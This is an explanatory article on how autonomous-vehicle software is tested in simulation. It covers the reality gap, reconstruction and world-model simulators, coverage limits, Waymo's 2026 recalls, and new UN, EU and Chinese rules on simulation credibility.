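The reality gap has several sources, and each can push the verdict in either direction:

| Gap | The simulator is too kind | The simulator is too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The pedestrian stands out against a plain, clean wall | Her computer-drawn body looks unlike anyone in the training images |
| Sensor physics | Lidar never loses points on dark, wet clothes | Simulated lidar returns fewer points than the real sensor |
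| Road users' behaviour | She always stops when a car approaches | She walks on as if the car weren't there |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes grip a damp road as if it were dry | The simulated car steers more sluggishly than the real one |
| Timing | Images reach the detector without delay | An overloaded computer delivers them late |

The braking example shows how much the last two can matter. The car needs 7.5 metres to stop for a pedestrian 9 metres ahead. If the real road is damp and the car brakes at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 7, it needs 9.4 metres and hits her at about 8 km/h. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds on the real car adds 1.7 metres, which is also enough for a collision. In both cases the detector could receive the same images in simulation and on the road.

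Comparing simulators with each other can't replace comparing them with a real vehicle. Snow did far more harm in Udacity than in Donkey Car, but that difference doesn't show which result is closer to what would happen on a road.

### Seven simulated cases on a test track

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a real vehicle. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with their hesitant pedestrian, who crosses as the car turns right at a junction. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, which detected obstacles with lidar. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this threshold leaves only 0.4 metres between the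 bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead, but more at the side.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team took seven cases to the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road, and ran them 23 times in all:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
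| Safe, and surrounded by safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation's unsafe verdict therefore held on the track in 62.5% of runs, and its safe verdict in 93.3%. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, which is generous because they come from only seven cases. Both unsafe cases failed at least twice on the track, so the 62.5% reflects variation between runs of the same case as well as false alarms.

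The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because far more cases passed in simulation than failed. If these rates held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 that failed in simulation would be real failures, and so would about 85 of those that passed. The 85 is certainly too high, because the team deliberately chose cases close to failure, and the only simulated pass that failed on the real vehicle was one of them. But a simulator can still miss more failures than it finds, even if only a small share of its passes are wrong.

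That miss was a near-collision, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the two cases that the team considered robustly safe (5.45 metres), so a large robustness value in a single run did not guarantee safety. The team had considered this case risky because similar parameter values led to failures.

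Part of the difference may have come from how the track tests were run, since the platform could not start the dummy automatically and someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for such errors, the team simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using values measured on the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two paths in metres or seconds. The average deviation was 5 to 11 between the real and simulated paths and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations, so a gap remained after the correction. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

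This study offers less evidence about perception testing than its headline figures suggest. The team replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs and attributed four to planning, with Apollo switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her, and one to a wrong prediction of her path. Only the collision came from perception, when Apollo failed to detect her for at least a second. The results are therefore mainly evidence that planning failures carry over from simulation to real vehicles. Failures may also carry over much less often in other settings, as with the sign attacks that worked on research models but seldom on commercial cars.

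Track tests are too slow to replace simulation. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that rate, driving each of the 1,294 cases once would have taken about 52 half-days.

### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

A track test shows whether a result from simulation changes on a real vehicle, but not which difference between simulation and reality changed it. To separate these differences, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made one part of the test real at a time. They used a small Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, and tracked its position with motion-capture cameras. One driving system was a DAVE-2 network trained on real laps of the first test room to steer from camera images. The other was a modular system that detected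 obstacles with the depth sensor.

Each system drove in up to four set-ups. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car moved around the room but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The fourth was fully real. These are the failures, meaning collisions or departures from the lane:

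| Test | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

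The same simulator overestimated the camera network's failures in one room and underestimated them in the other, so no single correction factor could fix both results. The network had seen real images of the first room, which is probably why the simulated version looked unfamiliar to it and caused more failures. The second room had a cluttered real background that the network had never seen, and the simulation probably failed to reproduce its effect.

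Appearance and sensing mattered more than the car's movement. The camera network still failed every time on the hard course when a real car was given simulated sensor data, but real sensor data fixed the problem. When the team gave the modular system's planner the obstacles' true positions, the system completed all eight runs on the real car and all eight in simulation. Its earlier failures on the real car had come from perception, and the simulator's clean depth data had hidden them.

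These comparisons are based on few runs. With eight runs each, a difference as large as four failures against none would arise by chance about 8% of the time. With three runs each, three failures against none would arise by chance 10% of the time. The strongest result is the false alarm on the hard course, where the difference of five failures against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Mixed reality and reality each produced 4 failures in 8 runs, with collisions at the same place, but this is too few runs to show that their failure rates are the same.

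Some of the study's other figures need more caution. When the real and simulated cars received identical steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% too small, but its right turns were much closer, which is plausible for a model tuned on right turns. The throttle figures are implausible because they have the simulated car travelling 30% further than the real one in three seconds at a 70% lower average speed. The errors nearly vanish for the real car with simulated sensors, as expected, because the simulator copies the real car's measured position in that set-up. Likewise, mixed-reality images closely resemble real ones because most of their pixels are real.

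The team also acknowledges that a small car, simple courses and a simulator without photorealistic graphics may have enlarged the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree. Mixed reality remains attractive for the jaywalking scene because a real car can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data.

### A laboratory has gaps too

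The golf-cart trial by Bloomfield and colleagues used two artificial environments, and the differences between them are hard to interpret. The main problem in the virtual one was a delay that grew to one second after about 20 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 8.3 metres in one second, more than its stopping distance in the braking example. The team had already limited the simulated lidar to the 30 degrees straight ahead to save time. They also tried to align the timestamps of the lidar and the object detector, but the delay remained and the tests were still unrepeatable.

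In the laboratory, the detector often mistook the printed car for a bed, and sometimes mistook nearby equipment for a fridge. It had made neither mistake in the simulator. But the laboratory may also have produced failures that would not occur on a road, since a printed panel in a small room is not much like one. The team proposed, among other remedies, deleting "bed" from the detector's possible answers, because "car" was often its second choice. This might well have improved the laboratory results without making the cart any safer in traffic.

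The room also distorted the distance measurements. To fit the tests in, the team shortened the distances at which the cart should slow and stop. Its vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances, but their readings varied widely at the shorter ones. The lidar's errors are more likely to matter outside the room. It was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed some obstacles there or misjudged their distance. The virtual tests had not revealed this because the simulated equipment worked better than the real equipment.

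### Why a better image may not give a better verdict

Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the reality gap in an October 2026 mapping and found that 76% tried to shrink it. Far fewer examined how the gap affects a test. The mapping groups the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Perception metrics appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34.

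A study that measures only images, even with several metrics, can show that simulated images have become more like real ones, but not that the simulated car now crashes in the same situations as the real car. To show that, researchers have to change one difference between simulation and reality at a time and record whether the driving changes, and then whether the test verdict changes.

Common image scores are a poor guide because they average over the whole picture. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a simulated image with a real one through the mean squared error (MSE) of their pixel values:

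$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Suppose a simulated image of 1,920 × 1,280 pixels has a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error of 65. A pedestrian 80 metres away fills about 250 of its 2.5 million pixels. If the simulator leaves her out and each of those pixels is wrong by 100, the error rises by only 1 and the PSNR falls by 0.07 decibels, even though the test no longer contains a pedestrian. Rendering the leaves on trees more accurately could easily raise the PSNR by more than that without changing the test result.

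Images that look alike to people can also produce different responses inside a network, according to the mapping. Better images also don't correct errors in simulated braking. Even with a perfect image of the damp road, a test would give the wrong result if the simulated car stopped as if the road were dry.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Conventional simulators draw scenes from hand-made 3D models. Reconstruction instead builds a model of a real street from camera and lidar recordings of a drive along it. One such model, the neural radiance field, is a network trained to output the colour and density at any point in space. It produces realistic images but is usually too slow for closed-loop tests, because drawing each pixel requires querying the network at many points along the line of sight.

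Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can depend on the viewing direction. To draw an image, the software projects them onto the camera's view and blends them from front to back:

$$C = \sum_{p=1}^{N} c_p\,\alpha_p \prod_{q<p}(1-\alpha_q),$$

where $C$ is the pixel's colour, and $c_p$ and $\alpha_p$ are the colour and opacity of the $p$-th Gaussian from the front. If the first has an opacity of 0.6 at that pixel, it supplies 60% of the colour. A second with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20%. An optimiser adjusts all the Gaussians until the blended images match the recording.

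In *Real2Sim*, Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026) optimised each scene for 50,000 steps, after which one consumer graphics card could render about 28 images per second. They separated each moving vehicle from the background by giving it its own cluster of Gaussians. A tester can therefore move a car into another lane, turn it or copy it, while the road surface, buildings and shadows still come from the real street. The method narrows the appearance gap considerably as long as the camera stays near the recorded path.

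In a test, the simulated car often leaves the path that the real car recorded. If the recorded car drove straight past a parked van and the simulated one swerves around a pedestrian, the simulator has to render a view of the van that no camera recorded. *CARLA-GS*, by Huang, Ma and Ke (2026), describes the resulting tears in the image, which are worst on nearby vehicles that the cameras saw from too few angles. These faults are most likely just after the car has done something unusual, which is also when the test result is decided. A detector error at that moment could be a false alarm caused by the reconstruction.

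*CARLA-GS* replaced poorly observed vehicles with more complete 3D models and pushed the Gaussians to form smooth surfaces. The smoothing roughly halved the error in surface direction, from 0.68 to 0.35, but lowered the image score from 29.7 to 29.0 decibels, about ten times the drop caused by the missing pedestrian in the example above. Anyone choosing a simulator by this score would have picked the version with bumpier surfaces, even though simulating lidar or showing a car from a new angle requires the right shape.

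A plain reconstruction has no physics, so a car moved within it can slide through another. *Real2Sim* gives objects mass, friction and bounce and treats each Gaussian as a particle that forces can move, while *CARLA-GS* uses CARLA to calculate how the cars move and then copies their positions back into the reconstructed street. Neither method makes a recorded driver react to the ego vehicle as the real driver would have. A car moved from sun into shade may also keep its sunlit colours.

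*RealityBridge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) repairs such faults with a video-generating model that corrects damaged objects, mismatched light and flicker in the edited reconstruction. Its restored videos scored 25.5 decibels, against 21.9 for the best of six other methods. But the model can also alter the pedestrians it repairs, and the team observed small changes to the structure of distant areas in difficult scenes. They therefore added a training reward for keeping objects in place, which compares a detector's boxes before and after the repair. The reward does not protect pedestrians the detector misses in the original rendering, and it most easily misses the distant ones, who most need testing.

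### Worlds that a model generates

A learned world model doesn't need a complete recording of the street. It learns from many drives to predict what the sensors will receive next:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta\big(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the sensor data at time $t$, $a_t$ is the ego vehicle's action and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned weights. In a closed-loop test, the driving software supplies each action. The car can leave the recorded path, and the model can supply a street, a storm or an animal that the test fleet never met.

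However, the generated world isn't guaranteed to stay consistent. *CARLA-GS* notes that such models may invent structures and have trouble keeping the geometry exact. If the jaywalker passes behind a van for a second, she should reappear on the other side at the right moment, in the same clothes, and in both the lidar data and the camera image. If she doesn't reappear, the car passes the test without having to avoid her. The model may also generate a person so close to the car that even perfect detection can't prevent a crash. A purely generated scene may have no ground-truth list of objects, in which case the tester can't rerun the failure with perfect perception to see whether the crash was avoidable.

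Checking a world model against recordings only partly shows whether its simulated failures would happen on real vehicles. The 2026 mapping points out that a simulation can match a recorded drive and still be wrong once the car departs from it. The mapping also recommends keeping the data for such checks separate from the data used to train the simulator and the driving system. If both have learned from the same fleet's data, they may miss the same unusual cases. For example, the simulator may draw reflective jackets as the fleet usually recorded them, which the detector finds easily.

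Robotaxi developers have nevertheless adopted world models quickly. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and calls its simulations "hyper-realistic". One example follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then continues with generated camera and lidar images. A spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that replaying recordings is insufficient because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. It also mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but that figure doesn't show how often the simulated verdicts are right.

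The chip company NVIDIA makes a similar case for its own world model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*. It argues that reconstructions depend too heavily on the original recording and handle new or fast-changing scenes poorly. Baidu presented Apollo World in November 2026. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that the company already uses it to test its Apollo Go service over complete trips, with simulated cars and pedestrians that react to the vehicle. Baidu hopes to reduce its road testing, which averages more than 700,000 kilometres for each new version of its driving model.

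The chief technology officer of Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, argues in KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate* that photorealistic scenes matter less than whether the simulated world preserves cause and effect, including how other road users respond. A developer with a large fleet could test this by keeping real near misses out of the training data, recreating the first few seconds of each, and publishing how often the simulated car and the real one ended up with the same result. It could count false alarms and false confidence separately.

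## What the tests cover and what they miss

Even if a simulator's results were always correct, they would apply only to the scenes that testers ran. Engineers measure how much they have tested as coverage, the share of items on a list that their tests include, so what 100% coverage means depends on what is on the list.

### What full coverage would show

Testers of ordinary software usually count the instructions, branches or paths that their tests run, according to Li and colleagues. Full branch coverage means the tests have taken both outcomes of every "if" in the program, but the program can still be wrong. A function that computes $1/(x-3)$ contains no "if", so a single test with $x = 5$ covers all of it, but the function fails at $x = 3$.

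Combinations of parameter values are the easiest part of a driving scene to test systematically. The 47 tests of the jaywalking scene included every pair of values. If a car passes them all, no pair of these values causes a failure by itself, because the test that contained it would have failed. The car may still fail when three particular values coincide, or at a walking speed between two of the four tested.

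A tester can also list the conditions in the operational design domain. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road make 60 combinations, and one passed test in each would count as full coverage. But a car that fails in 1% of runs under every combination would still have a 55% chance ($0.99^{60}$) of passing all 60 tests. Each category also covers a range of conditions, so "rain" could mean drizzle or a cloudburst that floods the road.

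Some test lists leave out certain conditions by definition. Li and colleagues limit their study to "nominal" conditions, which exclude roads with temporary construction sites, so a car could pass every test of that kind without encountering one.

Coverage of road situations means testing each type of junction, merge or crossing, with different starting positions and behaviour for the other road users. Full coverage would show that the car can handle at least one example of each type. To conclude more, the tester has to assume that one test represents many similar ones. Li and colleagues call one such assumption determinacy. If a car completes a left turn in a test that starts 40 metres before the junction, it should also complete the turn in a test that starts 20 metres before, with everything as it was at that moment in the first run. Most of the eight driving systems they tested lacked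 this property, and when such a system passes a test, the result is little evidence of how it would perform in any other run.

A test can also add to coverage without testing much. In one example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without slowing down. The car passes the test whether it drives well or recklessly, and it would pass even if its camera never detected the light.

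Finally, testers can look inside the perception network and calculate neuron coverage:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that exceeded a set threshold in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

Full neuron coverage means that every neuron was active at least once during the tests. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a network can reach 100% while missing every pedestrian. It also doesn't measure which neurons are active together. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have 1,048,576 possible patterns, but a single image that turns them all on gives full coverage. In the SimsV tests, neuron coverage of Apollo's lidar network exceeded 80%, although Apollo detected a typical pedestrian in only 30% of images.

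### Failures that a search cannot reach

All four measures are limited because a search can find only failures that its parameters, object library and sensor model can produce, and that its requirements count as failures. The jaywalking scene has 31 billion combinations, but none contains a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman the Uber vehicle killed in Tempe, so no search of that scene could find a failure involving one.

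A simple bound shows how much this can matter. Let $c$ be the share of real situations that the test model can represent, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the upper bound on the failure rate in those situations. Nothing is known about the rest, so the tester has to allow for failure in all of them:

$$p \le c\,p_{\text{in}} + (1 - c).$$

As calculated earlier, 1,000 independent random runs without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. If 1% of real situations lie outside the model, the overall bound is 1.3%. A million clean runs would reduce the overall bound only to just over 1%, even with a perfect simulator. The tester also can't measure $c$ by simulation, because a simulator has no data on the situations it leaves out.

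The boundary varies between simulators, but these examples are typical:

| Part of the test | Usually within reach | Often out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| People | Walking speed, path, clothing colour | A police officer's improvised hand signals |
| Objects | Cars, bins and cones from the library | Scaffolding poles that have fallen across a lane |
| Weather | Fog density, rainfall, height of the sun | Depth of standing water, ice under fresh snow |
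| Road | Lane width, junction shape, parked vehicles | Cones that the wind has moved, signs that contradict the map |
| Sensors | Noise, blur, lost lidar points, delay | Road salt drying unevenly on a lidar window |
| Requirement | Collisions, lane departures | Driving smoothly through a closed lane, if only collisions count |

Once testers have thought of them, they can make most of the cases in the last column testable by adding an object, a parameter or a rule. World models make this easier because nobody has to build each object by hand. But the tester still needs a reason to generate fallen poles and a requirement for how the car should respond to them.

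### Ten billion simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, a 2007 Turing Award winner and one of Li's co-authors, made coverage central to his criticism of the robotaxi industry in October 2026. *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports him saying that some American companies cite 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, and that this is no argument at all from a technical point of view.

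Sifakis argues that simulated miles mean nothing unless a company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. He sees a deeper problem, which is that no coverage criteria exist to show that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. Engineers have a mature theory of coverage for conventional software but not for autonomous vehicles, so he thinks nobody has a scientific basis for saying that a robotaxi is safe.

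Under the RAND formula, the upper bound on the death rate depends heavily on how the simulated miles were chosen. If ten billion accident-free miles were a random sample of real driving, and the simulator's results were correct, the death rate would be below 0.03 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, about one thirty-sixth of the human rate in the RAND report. If the company had instead simulated the same million miles of dry motorway ten thousand times, with identical results, the bound would be 300 deaths per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate, and it would apply only to dry motorways.

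Sifakis also explained why testing driving skills separately is not enough. By his count, an autonomous car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one on its own, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, not counting variations in weather or traffic.

Sifakis's argument against the bare mileage figure is sound, but his conclusion about robotaxis goes too far. Even in conventional software, full coverage doesn't prove a program safe, as the function that fails at $x = 3$ shows. Not every safety claim needs a coverage criterion, either. Real passenger trips sample a fleet's operating conditions, including hazards that nobody has listed, so a long road record is good evidence about the more common kinds of crash. Sifakis also has an interest in the debate. In June 2026 he became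 chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese company planning its own large robotaxi fleet.

Developers present simulation as an addition to road driving. Waymo bases its safety case on more than 200 million driverless miles and uses closed-loop simulation to look for rare events, such as a vehicle cutting across three motorway lanes, before its cars meet them. An AI system called the Critic reviews road and simulated driving for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable behaviour, and engineers handle the most complex cases. A separate onboard system checks that every path the driving software proposes stays within physical limits and obeys traffic laws.

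The Critic reviews both simulated and real driving, so Waymo could use it to make the link to real driving that Sifakis asks for, but the company's essay doesn't report how well the two agree. The essay does claim that Waymo can measure driving quality precisely "in any scenario", which can be true only of scenarios that its cars have met or its simulator can represent. The road record is the strongest part of Waymo's case. Simulation adds to that case mainly by finding faults, and the number of simulated miles is a poor measure of how well it finds them.

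### Waymo's recalls of 2026

In May and June 2026, two ordinary hazards, floods and roadworks, each led Waymo to recall nearly 4,000 vehicles. On 20 April, an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's recall filing for 3,791 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

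The car had detected the hazard, so the immediate error was in how it responded. Perception may still have contributed. Waymo didn't state in the filing how well the car had judged the depth of the water, and it left the field for the cause blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. NHTSA described this as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. About two weeks after the recall, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Restricting the operational design domain can prevent accidents, but it also raises the coverage figure without new tests or better software, because there are fewer conditions to test.

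The causes of the construction-zone incidents are less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended in July, gives Waymo's account of the first two groups. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo has said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | The cars did not recognise the signs |
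| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | The software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances"; remedy still in development |

The Phoenix incidents therefore point to perception, while those in the Bay Area could have come from perception, planning or both. Waymo's June update changed both perception and planning. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All the driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

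The problem of closed lanes persisted into the autumn, although the autumn incidents may have had a different cause. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. A separate recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A test for that failure needs an officer whose signals the car can interpret and an obstruction that then hides the officer.

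None of these accounts mentions Waymo's simulations. The company may never have tested such scenes, or its cars may have passed them in simulation and failed on the road. The commentary *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) assumes that floods and construction zones were part of training before release, but gives no evidence.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn closed-lane incidents, so a simulation that checked only for collisions would have passed the car in all of them, even if it had reproduced every cone.

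### What standards and regulators ask for

The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian against low sun. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation is one way to do this, but the standard doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

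ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to evaluate an automated driving system with scenarios. It separates disturbances to perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. Its benchmark for which crashes the system should prevent is a competent and careful human driver. It applies to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the jaywalking scene. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

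The main change in 2026 came in June, when the United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, while the Global Technical Regulation also suits countries without such approvals. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. The technical regulation combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

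These rules don't solve the problem Sifakis raised. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its tests covered enough, and an assessor has to judge the argument. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

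The date the rules start to apply is less certain. Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption. That seems too early for the UN Regulation, because the underlying treaty gives governments six months to object, which would delay its start until early 2027. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in each country through national law. Officials were still drafting guidance, including on simulation credibility frameworks, for a meeting in September 2026.

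A simulation is credible if there is evidence that it is good enough to support the conclusion the manufacturer draws from it. *面向自动驾驶产品准入的仿真可信度评估体系* (张, 吕 and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for Chinese vehicle approvals, divides the credibility assessment into management, analysis, verification and validation. For the jaywalking scene, management would include recording which versions of the simulator and the driving software produced each result. Analysis would establish what the simulation has to get right, such as braking distance, and what happens if it is wrong. Verification would check that the simulator solves its equations correctly, and validation would compare its results with real braking tests. If simulated stopping distances differ from the real ones by up to 0.5 metres, a run in which the car stops 0.3 metres short of the pedestrian shouldn't count as a pass.

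The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles have included similar requirements since 2022. Manufacturers that rely on simulation have to show what it can do, how accurate it is, and whether it suits the system and conditions they are testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended those rules in March 2026, and the amendment is in force.

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027 to cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves either with a person ready to take over or, in limited conditions, without one, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the final standard was published, lists an assessment of the safety case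 and conformity tests. 中国道路交通安全协会, a Chinese road-safety association, has drafted a method for testing compliance with traffic rules in simulation. The draft, *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统道路通行规定符合性 模拟仿真测试方法及要求* (2025), includes an assessment of the simulation's credibility.

Sifakis prefers this approach to that of the United States, where he says manufacturers mostly publish their own statistics without clear rules for proving safety. American regulators can act once cars are on the road, as the Waymo recalls show, but by then the public has already been exposed to the fault.

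### From the road back to the tests

Monitoring deployed vehicles is the main way to discover hazards that nobody put in the test model, and the new UN rules require manufacturers to do it. Waymo's review committee began examining the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, the day after five of them occurred, and met about the Bay Area incidents the day after they happened. Each time, it restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on the problem.

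To turn such an incident into a test, engineers first reconstruct it from the vehicle's recordings and check that the old software fails in simulation as it did on the road. If it doesn't, the simulation lacks something that contributed to the failure. They then add what was missing from the test model. For the construction zones, this could mean closure signs in the object library, a parameter for cone spacing, and a requirement that the car never enter a closed lane. A search can then vary the car's speed, the cone layout and the behaviour of nearby traffic.

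The commentary by 具身研习社 describes a research system, World Engine, that automates much of this. It finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variants for testing and further training. The commentary also describes a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a driving model safer in some situations and less safe in others. For example, a car that has learned to avoid cones might brake for a single cone on the hard shoulder. Engineers therefore have to add the new scenes to the old tests, and they should keep some variants out of training to check that the software hasn't just memorized the ones it was trained on.

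Road data can confirm a repair only slowly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and one of its cars enters a closed lane every 10 million miles. After an update, the fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without an incident, which would take seven and a half weeks, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even if the update had halved the rate, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without an incident. Simulated variants of the incident can reveal a bad repair much sooner, if the simulator reproduces the original failure.

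Monitoring can also miss perception failures, because the vehicle's record may not show them. If a car passes too close to a cyclist it never detected, the cyclist is missing from its object list and the drive looks smooth in its log. To find such cases, engineers have to re-examine the raw sensor data, for example with a larger network that is too slow to run in the car, or rely on reports from people who were there.
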